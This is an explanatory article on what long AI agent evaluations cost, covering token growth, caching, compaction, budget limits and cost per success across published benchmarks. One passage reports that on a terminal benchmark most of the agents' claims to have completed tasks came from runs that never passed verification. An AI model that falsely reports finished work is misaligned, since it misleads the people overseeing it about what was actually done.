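# The dollar cost of running multi-hour evaluations of AI agents

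## What counts as one run, and what its cost includes

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web. It keeps going until it finishes a task or hits a limit. Companies, universities and independent evaluators test agents by having them work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Often most of the money spent on each attempt goes to the company that serves the model, and the rest pays for rented machines and for checking the result.

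Published figures for the cost of one attempt differ by a factor of several thousand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or under $2 each. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about $90 per attempt at a long AI-research task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Other researchers have let a single attempt at speeding up the training of a small language model run for five days and cost up to $10,000.

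Much of this spread reflects real differences in the work, since five days of experiments should cost more than a short customer-service request. But publications also use "run" to mean different things, and a reader who misses this can misjudge the cost by a factor of a hundred or more.

### One run, one pass, one success

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt until the attempt ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and Kapoor's team calls it a "rollout". A *pass* is one run on every task in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calls a pass a "run", and so does *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) in its list of "per-run" costs. The most expensive "run" that Hugging Face lists for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, cost $1,610 for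 300 tasks, or about $5.40 per attempt. One attempt was therefore about 17 times cheaper than the $90 research task, though comparing $1,610 with $90 would make it look 18 times more expensive.

The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators add *repeats*, which are further independent runs of the same agent on the same task. The $90 figure comes from a study that ran each of seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the non-profit METR tracks the length of tasks AI agents can handle, reports six runs per task.

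One recent benchmark shows how far apart the units lie for a single model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models 77 tasks with a limit of three hours each. These are their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest and most expensive of the 15:

| Unit | What it covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One task, attempted once | $397 on average |
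| One pass | All 77 tasks, attempted once each | $30,581 |
| One pass with repeats | All 77 tasks, three runs each | About $92,000 (by multiplication; the study made single runs) |
| One success | All spending, divided by the number of tasks solved | $838 |

Even for the same model, a price per run means little unless we know what the agent was doing. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) also tested GPT-6 Astra in *AgentTime*. Their 666 main runs with it cost about $12,000 at list prices, or $18 a run, while the runs described above cost $397 each, about 22 times as much. Their 222 tasks include many short exam questions, and they asked the agent to work for minutes on most tasks.

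### What happens inside a run

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, fragments about as long as a short word. Providers charge by the million tokens, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Prices vary widely between models. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

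A *model call* is one request to the provider, which receives text and returns text. The *scaffold*, which many authors call an "agent harness", is the program that acts on the returned text. In one task from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the agent has to make the database program DuckDB answer queries faster without breaking its answers. The scaffold sends the model the written instruction, and the model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the source files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record of everything so far, and calls the model again with the longer record. Each round is a *step*. After dozens of steps, the agent may have edited the code, compiled it, timed it, found it slower than before and undone the change. The loop ends when the agent finishes or the run exhausts its *budget*, which is a limit on time, steps, tokens or dollars.

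Long runs repeat this many times. A run in that benchmark used about 262 model calls and 27 million tokens, averaged over the 15 models.

The commands execute in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that gives every run the same starting point and protects the evaluator's systems from the agent's mistakes. A *grader* then scores what the agent left behind. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of grader: ordinary code, such as a suite of software tests, which is fast and cheap; language models, which cost more; and human experts, who are slow and expensive. In AgentTime, the grader and the timer were outside the sandbox, so the agent could look at a clock but not alter its recorded runtime.

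Anthropic also points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the scaffold together. Cost also depends on both, since a different scaffold can send more text per step or allow more steps, which changes the cost of running the same model on the same task.

### Whose hours?

"Multi-hour" has two meanings, and only one of them involves the agent's working time.

The first is the time a person would need. METR's *time horizon* uses this measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating an agent's chance of success to human task length, and finds the length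 at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5 that length is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The calculation does not use the time GPT-5 itself spent working.

The second meaning is *wall-clock time*, the time that passes while the agent works. METR says agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully", largely because they take fewer actions. It gives no exact times because these depend heavily on the provider and the set-up. On its own leaderboard of business workflows, the company Flower lists an average human time of 5.4 hours, compared with about 63 minutes and $12.32 for GPT-5.5. If both times are averages per task, as seems likely, GPT-5.5 is about five times as fast. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

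METR's qualifier about successful tasks matters for cost because agents that fail often keep running until something stops them. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 24 minutes on the tasks it solved. Across all models, Li and colleagues found that 800 of the 1,135 runs with complete records used the full three hours and still failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may reflect repeated failures more than a demanding task.

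An evaluator can also ask an agent to work for more hours. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work 16 times longer on the same tasks, it ran about 12 times longer, and its score improved on 23% of them. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. A sleeping agent still occupies a sandbox but uses hardly any tokens.

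This is one reason a run's length is a poor predictor of its cost. Models also differ in speed and price. On the terminal benchmark, one step took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. Under the same three-hour limit, an average run cost $3.71 with hy4 and $397 with GPT-6 Astra.

### What the bill includes

The full cost of a run has four parts:

cost of a run = tokens + experiment compute + sandbox + grading

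The token term covers every model call the agent makes. Experiment compute is the machine time the agent's own experiments use, such as time on graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model. The sandbox term is the rent for the environment the agent works in. Grading covers the cost of scoring the result, including a judge model's tokens or a human reviewer's time.

In the PaperBench benchmark, agents replicate published machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face, one run on one paper with o1, an old OpenAI model, used about $400 of tokens. The run also used a GPU machine for 12 hours at $1.50 an hour, and that $18 covered both the experiments and the sandbox. Grading by a model judge cost another $66. The total was about $484, of which tokens made up 83%.

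The split between model and hardware costs varies with the kind of task. For *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents carry out machine-learning research, the estimate for the whole benchmark is a little over $300 of model use plus about $360 of GPU time, so the hardware costs more than the model. In AgentTime, the model use was worth about $86,000 at list prices, and the rented hardware cost about $7,000, or 8% of the total.

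Most published "costs per run" include only the first term, the cost of tokens. The $90 figure for the research task is one of these, even though some tasks in that study consist of training models or writing GPU code. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li et al.) and the terminal benchmark both multiply token counts by public prices, without the discount that providers give on *cached input*, text they have already processed and receive again. Their figures are therefore probably too high as token costs, and too low as full costs because the other three terms are missing. How far the two errors cancel depends on the task and the provider.

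### Cost per success

Someone who wants a task solved cares less about the price of an attempt than about the price of a solution. *Cost per success* is the mean cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed:

cost per success = C / p

If a run costs $30 on average and 25% of runs succeed, a success costs $120 on average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which here is four attempts at $30 each.

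This differs from the cost of a successful run, and the gap can be wide. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on the terminal tasks it solved and $664 on those it did not. Its cost per success has to carry the failures, which is how it reaches $838. (Dividing $397 by the model's 48.1% success rate gives $826. The small discrepancy probably arises because the study counts 37 solved tasks in its ranking and 36 in its analysis over time.)

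The formula assumes that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is only partly true of real agents. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest. Suppose the 25% in the example came from a benchmark where the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the others. The evaluator has still paid $120 per solved task. But someone who needs one particular task solved would either get it for $30 or keep paying without result, and couldn't tell which from the average.

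Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise a success. Benchmarks come with a grader, but a person with a new problem may have to check each answer by hand, and C excludes the cost of that checking. Agents' own reports of success are unreliable. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 92% of all claims to have completed a task came from runs that never passed verification. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the scaffold sent agents back to work after each false claim, so a failing run could make dozens of them.

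## How the token bill of a long run adds up

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole record of the run at every step. Each call therefore tends to cost more than the one before, and in a long run most of the billed tokens are text the provider has already processed many times.

Dead ends also add to the bill, because the evaluator pays to resend them at every later step if they stay in the record. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models as web-search agents, using a scaffold that kept failed searches and abandoned candidate answers in the record.

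### The growth formula

Let *c* be the number of tokens in the first call and *a* the number that each step adds, counting both the model's own output and the tool result. The first call sends *c* tokens, the next sends *c* + *a*, and the last of *n* calls sends *c* + (*n* − 1)*a*. Added together, this gives

total input = nc + an(n − 1)/2

The term *nc* is the starting text, sent *n* times. The rest is the accumulated history, which grows with the square of *n* because each step adds text and resends all the text before it.

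In a short run, the starting text makes up most of the input. If *c* is 5,000 and *a* is 1,000, the starting text and the history contribute equally at 11 steps, and the history contributes more after that. Going from 10 steps to 20 roughly triples the input, from 95,000 tokens to 290,000, while going from 400 to 800 multiplies it by 3.96.

### A 400-step run in dollars

Suppose an agent takes 400 steps with those same values, and the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step. The starting text accounts for 400 × 5,000 = 2 million input tokens, and the history accounts for 1,000 × 400 × 399 / 2 = 79.8 million. The run therefore uses 81.8 million input tokens and 400 × 300 = 120,000 output tokens.

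At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $409 and the output costs $3, for a total of $412. The last call sends 404,000 tokens and costs about $2.

Now suppose the provider charges $0.50 per million for cached input. The bill becomes

bill = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Only 404,000 input tokens are new when the scaffold sends them (5,000 at the start and 1,000 at each of the next 399 calls), and they cost $2.02. The other 81.4 million cost $40.70. With $3 for output, the total is about $46, a ninth of the price without caching. This total leaves out the extra that some providers charge the first time they store a piece of text. A premium of 25% would add about 50 cents.

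Caching makes the run much cheaper, but the cost still grows with the length of the run almost as steeply as it would without caching. Cached input accounts for 89% of the run's $46 cost, and an 800-step run would cost $171, nearly four times as much.

The prices in this example are those that Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, list for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Here is the same run at their prices for four models:

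| Model | Input / cached / output, per million tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | $412 | $46 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $413 | $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | $165 | $19 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 / $0.059 / $1.20 | $25 | $5 |

At Claude Opus 4.1's September 2025 list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, the run would have cost $1,236 without caching. Companies have released newer models since the study behind this table, so a current budget needs current prices, but it can use the same token counts.

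The token counts in the table are also fixed, but real agents differ a great deal in how many tokens they use. Bendinelli and colleagues gave agents recordings from simulated mechanical systems and asked which physical property had changed partway through. Depending on the condition, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $5.20 to $8.60 per run and GPT-5.5 cost $1.30 to $1.80. The two models have the same input prices, and GPT-5.5's output price is higher, but the Claude agent ran Python nearly twice as often and wrote several times as much code. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold (the software around the model), which may explain part of the difference.

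### What fills the history

Tool results can take up most of the history. In the same study, command output made up 77–80% of all the input GPT-5.5 processed over a run, counting it again each time the scaffold resent it. For the other three agents, the share was about 29–55%.

The cost of a long result also depends on when it arrives. Suppose a command prints a 10,000-token log at step 10 of the 400-step run. The scaffold sends that log 390 more times, which costs $19.50 without caching and about $2 with it. If the log arrived at step 390 instead, resending it would cost at most 50 cents.

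A scaffold's designer can limit this growth by capping what each tool returns. In Liu and colleagues' web-search scaffold, a search returns at most ten titles and their URLs, opening a page returns none of its text, and reading a page returns 3,000 characters, or up to 5,000 if the agent asks for more. Even with identical tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 read about 22,000 characters per task and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 38,000, though their answer scores were almost the same (54.4 and 53.9).

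Trimming the starting text saves less than expected and can increase total token use. When Bendinelli and colleagues removed the description of the physical system from the prompt, total use rose in three of the four cases they tested, probably because the agents did more analysis to make up for the missing information. In one condition, GPT-5.5's use rose from about 0.97 million to 1.80 million tokens per run. Accuracy fell in all four cases.

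### What interrupts caching

The discount applies only as far as a call matches an earlier one token for token from the beginning, because the provider is reusing intermediate calculations it saved for that text. If something near the start changes, the provider has to process everything from that point again, usually at full price.

A scaffold can accidentally prevent saved calculations from being reused. For example, writing the current time into the opening instructions changes the start of the text at every call. Editing the list of available tools during a run, or deleting old tool results to save space, can have the same effect. Saved calculations also expire, often within minutes of their last use, so an agent that waits for a long compilation or training job may come back to an empty cache.

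Cache misses are expensive late in a run. Step 400 of the example costs about 21 cents with a cache hit and $2.03 with a miss. If a random one in ten calls missed the cache, the whole run would cost about $82 instead of $46.

Most input seems to get the discount, at least in short runs. GPT-5.5's runs on the noisier recordings averaged between 0.97 and 1.19 million tokens, which would cost about $5 to $6 per run at the full input price. Bendinelli and colleagues calculated average costs of only $1.30 to $1.80 across their main conditions. Runs with long waits may get the discount on less of their input.

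One way to avoid paying for tokens while jobs run is to manage the jobs without a language model. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs whole series of machine-learning experiments, some of which train a model for 20 minutes. An ordinary program submits the jobs, watches them and assigns the next piece of work without calling a language model.

### The context window and compaction

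Every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. The 400-step run ends with a call of 404,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would reach its limit at about step 196, and the scaffold would have to end the run or shorten the history.

Many scaffolds shorten the history by *compaction*, in which the model summarises it and then carries on from the summary. Suppose the scaffold does this after steps 100, 200 and 300, and each summary is 10,000 tokens long. Total input falls from 81.8 million tokens to 25.1 million, including the three calls that produce the summaries. The bill drops from $46 to about $18 with caching, and from $412 to $129 without it.

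Regular compaction also makes the price of a long run grow roughly in proportion to its length, because after the first compaction, each 100 steps costs about as much as the previous 100. Writing a 10,000-token summary costs 25 cents. The cache does not yet hold the summary, so it is first processed at the full input price, which adds only 5 cents.

The calculation assumes that the agent still needs 400 steps. This may be optimistic, because if the summary leaves out a file name or the result of a failed test, the agent may have to find it again. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) reports that agents in long runs commonly put off summarising, lose evidence to compaction and then keep rediscovering the same information. The benchmark replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day while agents forecast events. To reduce the problem, the researchers built a scaffold that tells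 the agent how much context it has left after each tool call and makes it save notes before moving to the next day with a cleared context.

Runs of this length could not happen without some way of shortening the history. The best agent in that study, GPT-5.5, took 3,700 turns and used 12.4 million tokens in one run, compacting its history several times. That total almost certainly counts each token once, because it averages only about 3,350 tokens per turn, and a history that short would not need compacting. If a scaffold kept the full history and resent it every turn, the formula gives almost 23 billion input tokens, which would cost about $11,500 even at GPT-5.5's cached price.

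The actual bill would depend on the average length of the history between compactions, which Goel and colleagues do not give. If we assume an average of 100,000 tokens per call, the run would use 370 million input tokens. These would cost about $240 if caching worked perfectly and $1,850 if it never worked, excluding the cost of output.

### Reasoning that nobody sees

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, but they generally bill the full text at the output price. That price is four times the full input price for MiniMax M2.7 and five or six times for the other three models in the table.

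If the model in the 400-step example wrote 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens at every step, that would add 400,000 output tokens and $10, for a total of about $56 with caching. This assumes that the reasoning is dropped from the history after each step. Some setups keep it so that the model can build on it, in which case each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history instead of 1,000, and the total comes to about $97.

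A saved transcript is not enough to reconstruct a bill because it can omit hidden reasoning. Liu and colleagues, for example, record the reasoning text their scaffold can observe and say that this text excludes the model's unobserved internal states. To price hidden reasoning, an evaluator needs the token counts that the provider reports with each call.

Most providers let users choose how much a model reasons, but extra reasoning is not always worth paying for. In the forecasting benchmark, Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased up to the "high" setting, but did not improve further at the next setting.

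### How well the formula fits real runs

The average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 used 262 model calls and 27 million tokens. If a run starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds about 750, the formula gives that total, so the example's 1,000 tokens per step looks reasonable for terminal work. The match is rough because the figures average over 15 models and very different runs.

AlphaLab provides a harder test. In each campaign, an agent called the Strategist proposes experiments, and Workers write the code and analyse the results. A shared document, the playbook, records what they have learned. A campaign is one run in which several agents share the work. Hogan and colleagues capped each at 50 experiments, and campaigns took 12 to 48 hours. These are their logs, with the average input per call calculated from them:

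| Task and model | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per call | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, GPT-5.2 | 2,892 | 84.3M | 0.98M | 29,000 | $150 |
| Language-model training, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,512 | 116.9M | 1.5M | 47,000 | $200 |
| Language-model training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4,192 | 195.3M | 3.4M | 47,000 | $120 |
| Traffic forecasting, GPT-5.2 | 3,415 | 73.5M | 1.4M | 22,000 | $180 |
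| Traffic forecasting, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,787 | 92.2M | 1.7M | 33,000 | $200 |
| Electricity forecasting, GPT-5.2 | 4,963 | 133.8M | 1.8M | 27,000 | $190 |
| Electricity forecasting, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,289 | 144.7M | 1.8M | 34,000 | $200 |

The costs are for model calls only and leave out GPU time.

If the first campaign had been one continuous conversation that grew by 1,000 tokens per step, the formula would give about 4.2 billion input tokens. The logged total was 84 million, one fiftieth of that, probably because the work was split among many separate conversations. Each Worker gets a single task and learns what other Workers found only through the playbook. The formula applies to each conversation separately, so dividing a run among agents reduces input tokens in much the same way as compaction.

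The output figures fit this explanation. Output was between 1% and 2% of input in every campaign, compared with 0.15% in the 400-step example. The models wrote about 340 to 810 tokens per call, more than the example's 300 but of the same order of magnitude. The history differs more, averaging 204,500 tokens per call in the example and 22,000 to 47,000 in AlphaLab.

Hogan and colleagues report that the Strategist's context still grew roughly in line with the length of the campaign, because at each turn it received the playbook, the current rankings and the recent experiment reports. Experiments cost $3 to $4 on average, and late ones cost more than early ones.

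The dollar column is less reliable than the token counts. All three Claude Opus campaigns are listed at about $200, although their input ranges from 92 to 145 million tokens, so these must be rough estimates. At the list prices above, the Opus language-model campaign would cost $622 with no caching and $96 if every input token were cached. It would cost $200 if about 80% of the input were cached, but the paper doesn't report the cached share.

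The researchers repeated the experimental phase of GPT-5.2's language-model campaign, the phase that uses 97–98% of all tokens. Each repeat used 74 to 97 million input tokens, about as many as the original, but cost only $50 to $70 instead of $150. Different treatment of cached input could produce a gap of this size, but the paper doesn't explain it.

### Why one run has several prices

An evaluator who knows only the total input and output tokens can multiply them by list prices. This gives an upper limit on the token cost that anyone can check, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 estimates costs this way. For a long conversation, the limit can be far too high, by a factor of nine in the 400-step example. Applying the cached price gives a figure closer to the actual bill, but that figure depends on how well caching worked in that run, which another evaluator may not be able to reproduce.

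Goel and colleagues found metered access to the most expensive models too costly for long runs, so they ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on their providers' coding subscriptions, at about $220 a month each. They guess that the same experiments might have cost around ten times as much at metered prices, but they show no token calculation to support this.

Under a monthly fee, the price per run also depends on how many runs fit into the month. The study ran each model at least three times. If three runs fitted into one month of one plan, each would have cost about $73, and if ten fitted, $22. Once the month is paid for, another run costs nothing extra until the plan's usage limit is reached. That may well be the relevant price for a research group deciding whether to run one more test, but it is of little use to an organisation that needs hundreds of runs at once, or to a reader who wants to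 know what the work would cost on ordinary terms.

In the same study, Qwen3.6 Plus took the fewest actions of any model tested but cost about $150 per run at metered prices, compared with about $50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers paid for Qwen through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. They don't break down either bill, so the difference could come from token prices, longer histories or poorer caching.

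List prices with the cached discount are probably the fairest basis for comparing models, provided the evaluator gives the date of the prices and treats every model alike. For planning a budget, an invoice from a similar run is better. Either way, a dollar total is much more useful with separate counts of new input, cached input and output, because readers can then apply their own prices. The AlphaLab paper reports total input without separating new from cached, so its Opus language-model campaign could have cost anywhere from $96 to $622 at list prices.

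## How budgets and stopping rules set the price

The example run cost $46 because its limit was 400 steps. In a real evaluation, the evaluator chooses the limit. On hard tasks, that limit largely determines the cost, because an agent that hasn't found a solution often keeps working until it reaches the limit.

### The curve of score against spending

METR describes an agent's performance as a function *s*(*x*), the score the agent reaches after spending *x*. The spending can be in dollars, tokens or time, and the score can be the result on one task or the share of a benchmark's tasks solved. A single score describes the agent well enough if the curve flattens after a little spending, but it means little without the amount spent if the curve is still rising.

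Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, and each run stops as soon as the agent solves the task. It solves 40 tasks at an average cost of $5, another 10 at an average of $30, and two more at an average of $75. It fails to solve the other 48 and spends its entire budget on each.

| Limit per run | Tasks solved | Total bill | Cost of each additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | $800 | $20 |
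| $50 | 50 | $3,000 | $220 |
| $100 | 52 | $5,450 | $1,225 |

Failures account for most of the bill. At the $100 limit, the 48 failed runs cost $4,800 of the $5,450.

Most evaluators set a *fixed budget* for each run and report the score the agent achieves within it. They know the maximum bill in advance because it is the number of runs times the limit. But a failure means only that the agent didn't solve the task within that budget. Of the 60 failures at the $10 limit, 12 would have been successes at $100.

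An evaluator can instead raise spending until the score reaches a plateau, as METR tries to do in its time-horizon work. Failures are then better evidence about the agent's ability, but the evaluator can't know the total cost in advance and has to spend past the plateau to confirm it. In the example, raising the budget from $50 to $100 costs $2,450 and mainly confirms that the extra money hardly helps. Some curves never flatten, so this rule gives no score for them. Others flatten only because the agent reached the scaffold's step limit.

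The third option is to fix a *target score* and measure what it costs to reach it. On a single task, this means stopping when the grader accepts the answer. The result is a price, which makes it easy to see how much cheaper a given level of performance has become. An agent may never reach the target, so evaluators still need a spending limit, and a failure again means only that the agent did not succeed within that limit.

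Evaluators can use one long run to measure an agent's performance at every budget up to the run's limit, by looking up what the agent had achieved after spending $10 or $50, instead of paying for a separate run at each budget. METR points out that this works only if the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. Someone with a week to solve a problem may start differently from someone with a day. METR therefore recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

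### How much larger budgets help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured these curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted each of 398 tasks from five benchmarks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs.

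The scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and let the agent submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. A run also ended when a judge model found that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

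The gains from going beyond the usual budgets varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual limit per run, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
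| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that more computing raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in software development. The two software gains look small by comparison, probably in large part because of the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the usual range, so their 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench excludes everything the agents solved between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens.

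The usual range for SWE-Bench Pro is wide because some evaluators allow 50 turns and others allow 250. Five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens, more than the 25-fold increase expected if input grew with the square of the number of turns.

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

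A model's score was counted as having plateaued if the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the results differed between models and between runs with and without feedback. The average gain between 16 and 30 million tokens was 0.27 points, or almost exactly 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is the threshold for counting a curve as still improving, so small differences could put a curve on either side of it. In a set of 500 runs (100 tasks, five runs each), two late successes are enough to pass the threshold.

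The study also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests, which cover a partly different set of models. One is a set of 71 tasks in which the agent must break into a system and find hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

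An earlier post by AISI, based on work with the company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cybersecurity tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. A low limit can therefore hide progress as well as ability. AISI has acknowledged that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

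The study's curves are based on the best answer so far, so they can never fall, and they look better than a user's experience would be. Without feedback, an agent may submit the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one, and the run still counts as a success. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

### What a token limit costs in dollars

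Converting a token limit into dollars requires the mix of tokens. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, recorded it for agents that used GPT-5.5 to speed up a computer program over long runs. With one system, 93.1% of the tokens were cached input, 5.6% were new input and 1.3% were output. At the GPT-5.5 prices in the earlier table, AISI's limit of 50 million tokens comes to:

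- 46.6 million cached input tokens: $23.28
- 2.8 million new input tokens: $13.98
- 0.65 million output tokens: $19.50

The total is about $57. The other mixes in the same study give between $49 and $63, and without caching the first mix would cost $266. The $57 estimate fits the little AISI has published about its costs. McFadyen and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations lists a $60 cost limit for AISI runs of up to 50 million tokens.

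At $57 each, five runs on all 71 cybersecurity tasks would cost about $20,000 per model if every run reached the limit. Raising a limit only adds to the cost of runs that would have reached the old one. Raising the SWE-Bench Pro limit from 16 to 30 million tokens would add up to $16 per run at the same rate, but only 8% of runs without feedback and 0.3% of runs with feedback reached 30 million tokens. Most of the others stopped because the agent had solved the task or kept repeating itself.

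Stopping at the first correct answer also saves money. On Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens, compared with 13.2% of runs with feedback. An evaluator could get this saving without helping the agent by checking each answer silently and ending the run when one is correct.

Readers can rarely do this conversion for published scores. Of the 61 sources in McFadyen and colleagues' survey, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. The original SWE-Bench Pro paper is an exception. It capped each run at $2 and 50 turns. A run that used 30 million tokens would cost about $34 at the rate above, so the budgets behind two scores on the same benchmark can differ by a factor of 17.

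### A limit of $300 per problem

Some evaluators set the limit directly in dollars. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A run ends when the checker accepts a proof, or after $300 or 72 hours of work.

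One pass consists of 68 attempts with a budget of $300 each, so it can cost at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that every failed attempt ran out of budget. GPT-6 Astra's two successes and 66 failures therefore cost $20,265, which is very close to the limit, unlike on SWE-Bench Pro.

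That is the official cost of Astra's pass, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the benchmark, used more. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold calculated spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about twice as much, so runs that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. At Astra's real prices, the whole pass must have cost about $36,000–38,000.

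Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405. The same run would have counted as a success if Astra's prices had been 26% lower. A dollar limit shows realistically what a buyer gets, but it makes the score depend on prices the provider can change. The correction has another weakness, because the agent could see its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display showed about $160, so it probably paced itself for a longer run.

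Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The benchmark pass alone suggests a cost of about $10,000 per solution. Much of the extra money paid for attempts at problems that Astra never solved, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures.

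The recorded cost of each solution allows a rough estimate of what other limits would have achieved. For each of the five conjectures, we can take the share of attempts that succeeded within a given limit, and add up the shares:

| Limit per run | Expected solutions per pass | Maximum bill per pass |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | $6,800 |
| $200 | 1.2 | $13,600 |
| $300 | 2.0 | $20,400 |
| $700 | 2.9 | $47,600 |
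| $1,400 | 3.2 | $95,200 |

Raising the spending limit from $200 to $300 costs about $8,000 per additional solution, raising it from $300 to $700 costs about $30,000, and raising it from $700 to $1,400 costs about $190,000. The last two figures may be too high, because some of the failed attempts probably had smaller budgets and might have succeeded with more. The best limit also depends on what a solution is worth. Spending $30,000 may be reasonable to settle an important conjecture, but not to gain one more point on a leaderboard.

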